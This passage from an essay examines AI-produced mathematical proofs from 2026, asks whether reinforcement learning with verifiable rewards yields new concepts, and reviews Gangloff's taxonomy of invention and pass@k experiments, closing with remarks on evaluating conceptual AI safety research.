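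Understanding the proof will take much longer. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge tried to turn it into ordinary mathematical prose and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Someone who read 100 pages every working day would need about ten years to finish. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

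The proof seems to have come by the third route, sheer labour, but this could be wrong. A library of 17 million lines must contain many definitions, and one of them might be the concept that makes the theorem easy to understand. Researchers could look for it by listing the library's definitions that are missing from Mathlib and measuring how much longer the proof becomes without each one. Even if they found it, they might not know whom to credit. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more earlier.

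| Result | Route | New concept | Signs of reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | Connection | None reported | Mathematicians followed the argument |
| Erdős problem 1196 | Connection | None, but a new use of two known tools | Sanderson expects specialists to be able to extend it |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Connection | None | Number theorists are working through it |
| VP ≠ VNP | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
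| Riemann hypothesis | Apparently long labour | Unknown | None reported |

The last column is weak evidence of the proofs' value, because the proofs are only weeks or months old and unusual papers typically take at least four years to show their advantage in citations. Aaronson (2026), a leading computer scientist, predicts in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's October papers could use them "to do all sorts of new things", but this prediction doesn't show that anyone has used them yet.

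OpenAI's system has evidently made good use of a concept outside its original setting, though the concept came from a mathematician, Roman Sauer. His favourite trick replaces a geometric space with a different kind of object from the study of long-run averages. He recounts in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the trick appears in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

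We also can't say how much of this is due to RLVR. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer note in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, along with condensed summaries of the attempts. Prompts and summaries don't show which rewards shaped the model. Outsiders can also check every line of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without learning how Anthropic trained the models that helped write it. The developers may have used human ratings, learned judges or rewards for intermediate ideas as well as checkers.

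### What a count of solved problems measures

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and counted how many had recently fallen. In the six months to December 2026, 32 of the top 100 did. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and it amounts to 64 a year, compared with a previous record of four.

OpenAI's October release contributed many of the results. According to Leech and colleagues, the company posed about 4,000 problems to its model and published 372 results. OpenAI counts 63% of these, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost between $100 and $1,000.

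These figures are overwhelming evidence that AI systems can solve problems that people had posed, but the count would be much the same whether or not the solutions contained new concepts. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis counts as one solved problem, and would still count as one if it had founded a new branch of mathematics. Sauer's trick, an old concept, contributed to the count twice because it helped with two problems.

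A list of open problems can also miss a new concept, because each entry is a question in existing terms. Abel had already settled the quintic by 1831, so the invention of group theory would not have changed the number of problems solved. Sanderson pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that many mathematicians don't work towards a particular problem. Those in the Langlands programme look for connections between distant fields, expecting that these will eventually solve problems nobody has yet linked to them.

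Another weakness of lists of smaller problems is that newly recorded solutions may be old. Thomas Bloom maintains a website of problems that Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but that some had been solved years earlier and the existing solutions had only just been found or confirmed. Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones. He wanted to find out where existing methods stop working. Knowing this helps mathematicians judge the need for new concepts better than knowing how many problems have been solved.

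*The End of Mathematics* (2026), by the mathematician Daniel Litt, describes a future in which AI systems far surpass people at mathematics and produce a great many results, yet progress stalls. Litt offers this as a scenario to avoid, not as a prediction. A count like djbinder's would keep rising in that scenario, at least until the list ran out.

In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao proposes giving less credit to whoever solves a problem first and putting more weight on digesting proofs, until a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something only counts as a proof if it gives people insight. The Lean code establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not one accepts their definition. But a new concept would most likely appear in the right proof,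 in Tao's sense, and a reward for solving the problem gives no further credit for finding that proof after the first one.

### Claims about what AI cannot invent

Silvère Gangloff, who ran the tests on Mathlib's landmark theorems, argued in August 2026 that some kinds of mathematical invention are beyond current AI systems. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026), he divides invention into four kinds and says which part of each he thinks a system can do.

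| Kind of invention | Example | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive: formalise an existing practice | Turing's machine, modelled on a clerk following rules | Score a proposed formalisation by what follows from it | Choose which practice to formalise |
| Analogical: borrow from science | Entropy, taken from physics | Little so far | Most of it, until models can experiment on simulated worlds |
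| Problem-driven: solve a problem | Galois's groups | Find a counterexample or construction | Build a theory that reorganises the subject |
| Bridging: connect distant fields | Algebra and geometry of knots | Spot a link between known quantities | Invent the theory that links them |

The entropy example shows what he means by borrowing. Mathematicians in the 1950s could not tell whether endless sequences of coin tosses and of rolls of a three-sided die were equivalent as abstract systems. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted the physicists' notion of entropy to such systems. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss and a fair three-sided die has about 1.58 bits per roll, so the two systems are not equivalent. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that any two systems of this kind with equal entropy are equivalent.

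Gangloff distinguishes conjectures that generalise a pattern from those that serve as stepping stones to other results. The Collatz conjecture is of the first kind. It says that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1, and people believe it because it has worked for every number tried. Gerhard Frey provided an example of the second kind when he proposed that any counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce an elliptic curve with an impossible combination of properties. Mathematicians then set out to prove that no such curve could exist, because that would prove the theorem. Gangloff thinks AI systems can search for stepping stones among known objects but could not have come up with Frey's curve.

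He gives the same reason throughout. He thinks current systems recombine pieces they have learned and search among candidates of a given type, so they can find new members of a known category but not a new category. He calls this a conjecture about how the systems work and says it would fail "the moment a system proposes a new category of object" that later proves valuable.

Results from the autumn of 2026 undermine part of the pattern he relied on, which was that nearly all the headline results from AI systems that choose what to search for were counterexamples or constructions. Only 78 of the 372 October results, or 21%, are counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a similar share, a fifth, of AI solutions to the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human solutions over the past decade. VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis are both universal claims,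 the first about every possible fast method and the second about every nontrivial zero.

Gangloff could reply that people chose these problems, so his observation doesn't cover them. He also lists deduction from given axioms as something that systems do well. Even so, his taxonomy groups "universal or structural" achievements together, and the autumn results show a difference between the two. AI systems have proved major universal theorems, but nobody has yet identified a theory in those proofs that reorganises a subject.

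The bridging row also needs an update. In work on knots published in 2021, a model found a statistical link between algebraic and geometric quantities, and people then worked out the theorem that explains it. OpenAI's system both found the links between ideas for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and proved the theorem that depends on them. But the proof needed no new concepts, so Gangloff can still class it as a link between existing ideas.

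This flexibility makes Gangloff's claim hard to test, because almost any success can look like recombination once people understand it. Groups are sets of permutations, and Lagrange and Cauchy had studied permutations long before Galois's memoir, so a sceptic in 1831 could have said that Galois only recombined known objects. Gangloff concedes that every definition is built from existing pieces. His test is whether an idea turns out to be short and leads to results that nobody could prove before. People can usually judge that only much later, so his forecast faces the same delay as a reward for significance.

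Gangloff is less convincing when he says that some mathematics is beyond these systems in principle, not just beyond their present speed. Definitions are text, and a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible next token. If a definition takes 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/2, it will write that definition about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. That is far too rare to be useful in practice, but training can change the probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, whom Gangloff cites, makes a more modest claim about the systems' limits. In his experience, they search more widely than any mathematician but are worse at judging which lines of search to drop.

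### Whether training adds skills or sharpens old ones

Controlled experiments have tested how far RLVR extends what a model can do. Researchers usually give a model k attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves at least once, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A made-up example shows why k matters. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

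| | Average over A and B, 1 attempt | Average over A and B, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Yang Yue and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards made models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. On tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem, but worse when each had many. The original models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models relied on. Learning from a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

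A model that makes hundreds of attempts at a question with a numerical answer may sometimes be right by luck. Xumeng Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as correct only if another model also judged its reasoning sound, and the trained models still kept their lead on competition problems. Lean avoids the problem of lucky answers because it checks every step of a proof. Andre He and colleagues' experiments with Lean give some support to Yue's side, because plain GRPO mostly raised the probability of proofs that the model was already likely to write.

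Other experiments from 2025 found that models gained new abilities through training. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original could not solve in any number of attempts, and it improved most where the original had been weakest. Yiyou Sun and colleagues trained models on families of programming problems that the original models could not solve. Scores stayed near zero for a long time and then suddenly rose. The researchers first gave partial credit for passing some of the tests, because a model that never succeeds learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward.

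In the experiment most relevant to the results of 2026, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names so that it could not have seen them before. After reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, the model could handle longer combinations it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. RLVR can therefore teach a general skill of combining known pieces, which is roughly the skill shown in the proofs on Sanderson's first route.

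None of these experiments asked a model to invent the pieces. Some critics doubt that RLVR could teach this in mathematics, because a research problem may need an idea that no training problem called for. A Go program that learns by playing against itself, by contrast, can discover new patterns of play during training and use them in later games. In the October results, a system found the ideas it needed for hundreds of problems in about three hours each, so it doesn't always need to have the right idea in advance. But in the solutions that experts have explained, the idea was a new use of existing concepts.

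A more direct test would be to remove a concept from all of a model's training data, then train the model on problems that are very hard to solve without it. The mathematical concept of a group would be a natural choice. If the model reinvented groups, or something that served the same purpose, that would be the first clear evidence for the reply from hard problems. If it solved the problems by long calculation instead, the experiment would show that even very hard problems don't force a capable solver to form the concept.

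### Research without a checker

AI safety research, which tries to ensure that AI systems reliably do what people intend, also depends on new concepts. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers experiments easier to evaluate than conceptual work, such as arguments about how a system more capable than its overseers would behave. He suggests using automated experimental research to help make the conceptual work trustworthy. The mathematics of 2026 supports his concern about evaluation, because the systems' clearest successes came on precisely stated problems whose solutions a program could check. Conceptual safety research often lacks even that check on correctness. If RLVR speeds up measurable work on AI capabilities more than conceptual work on safety, the safety work could fall behind. Errors are also more dangerous in safety research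 than in mathematics, where a useless definition in a Lean library leaves every theorem true. A persuasive but mistaken argument that a system is safe could lead people to deploy it.
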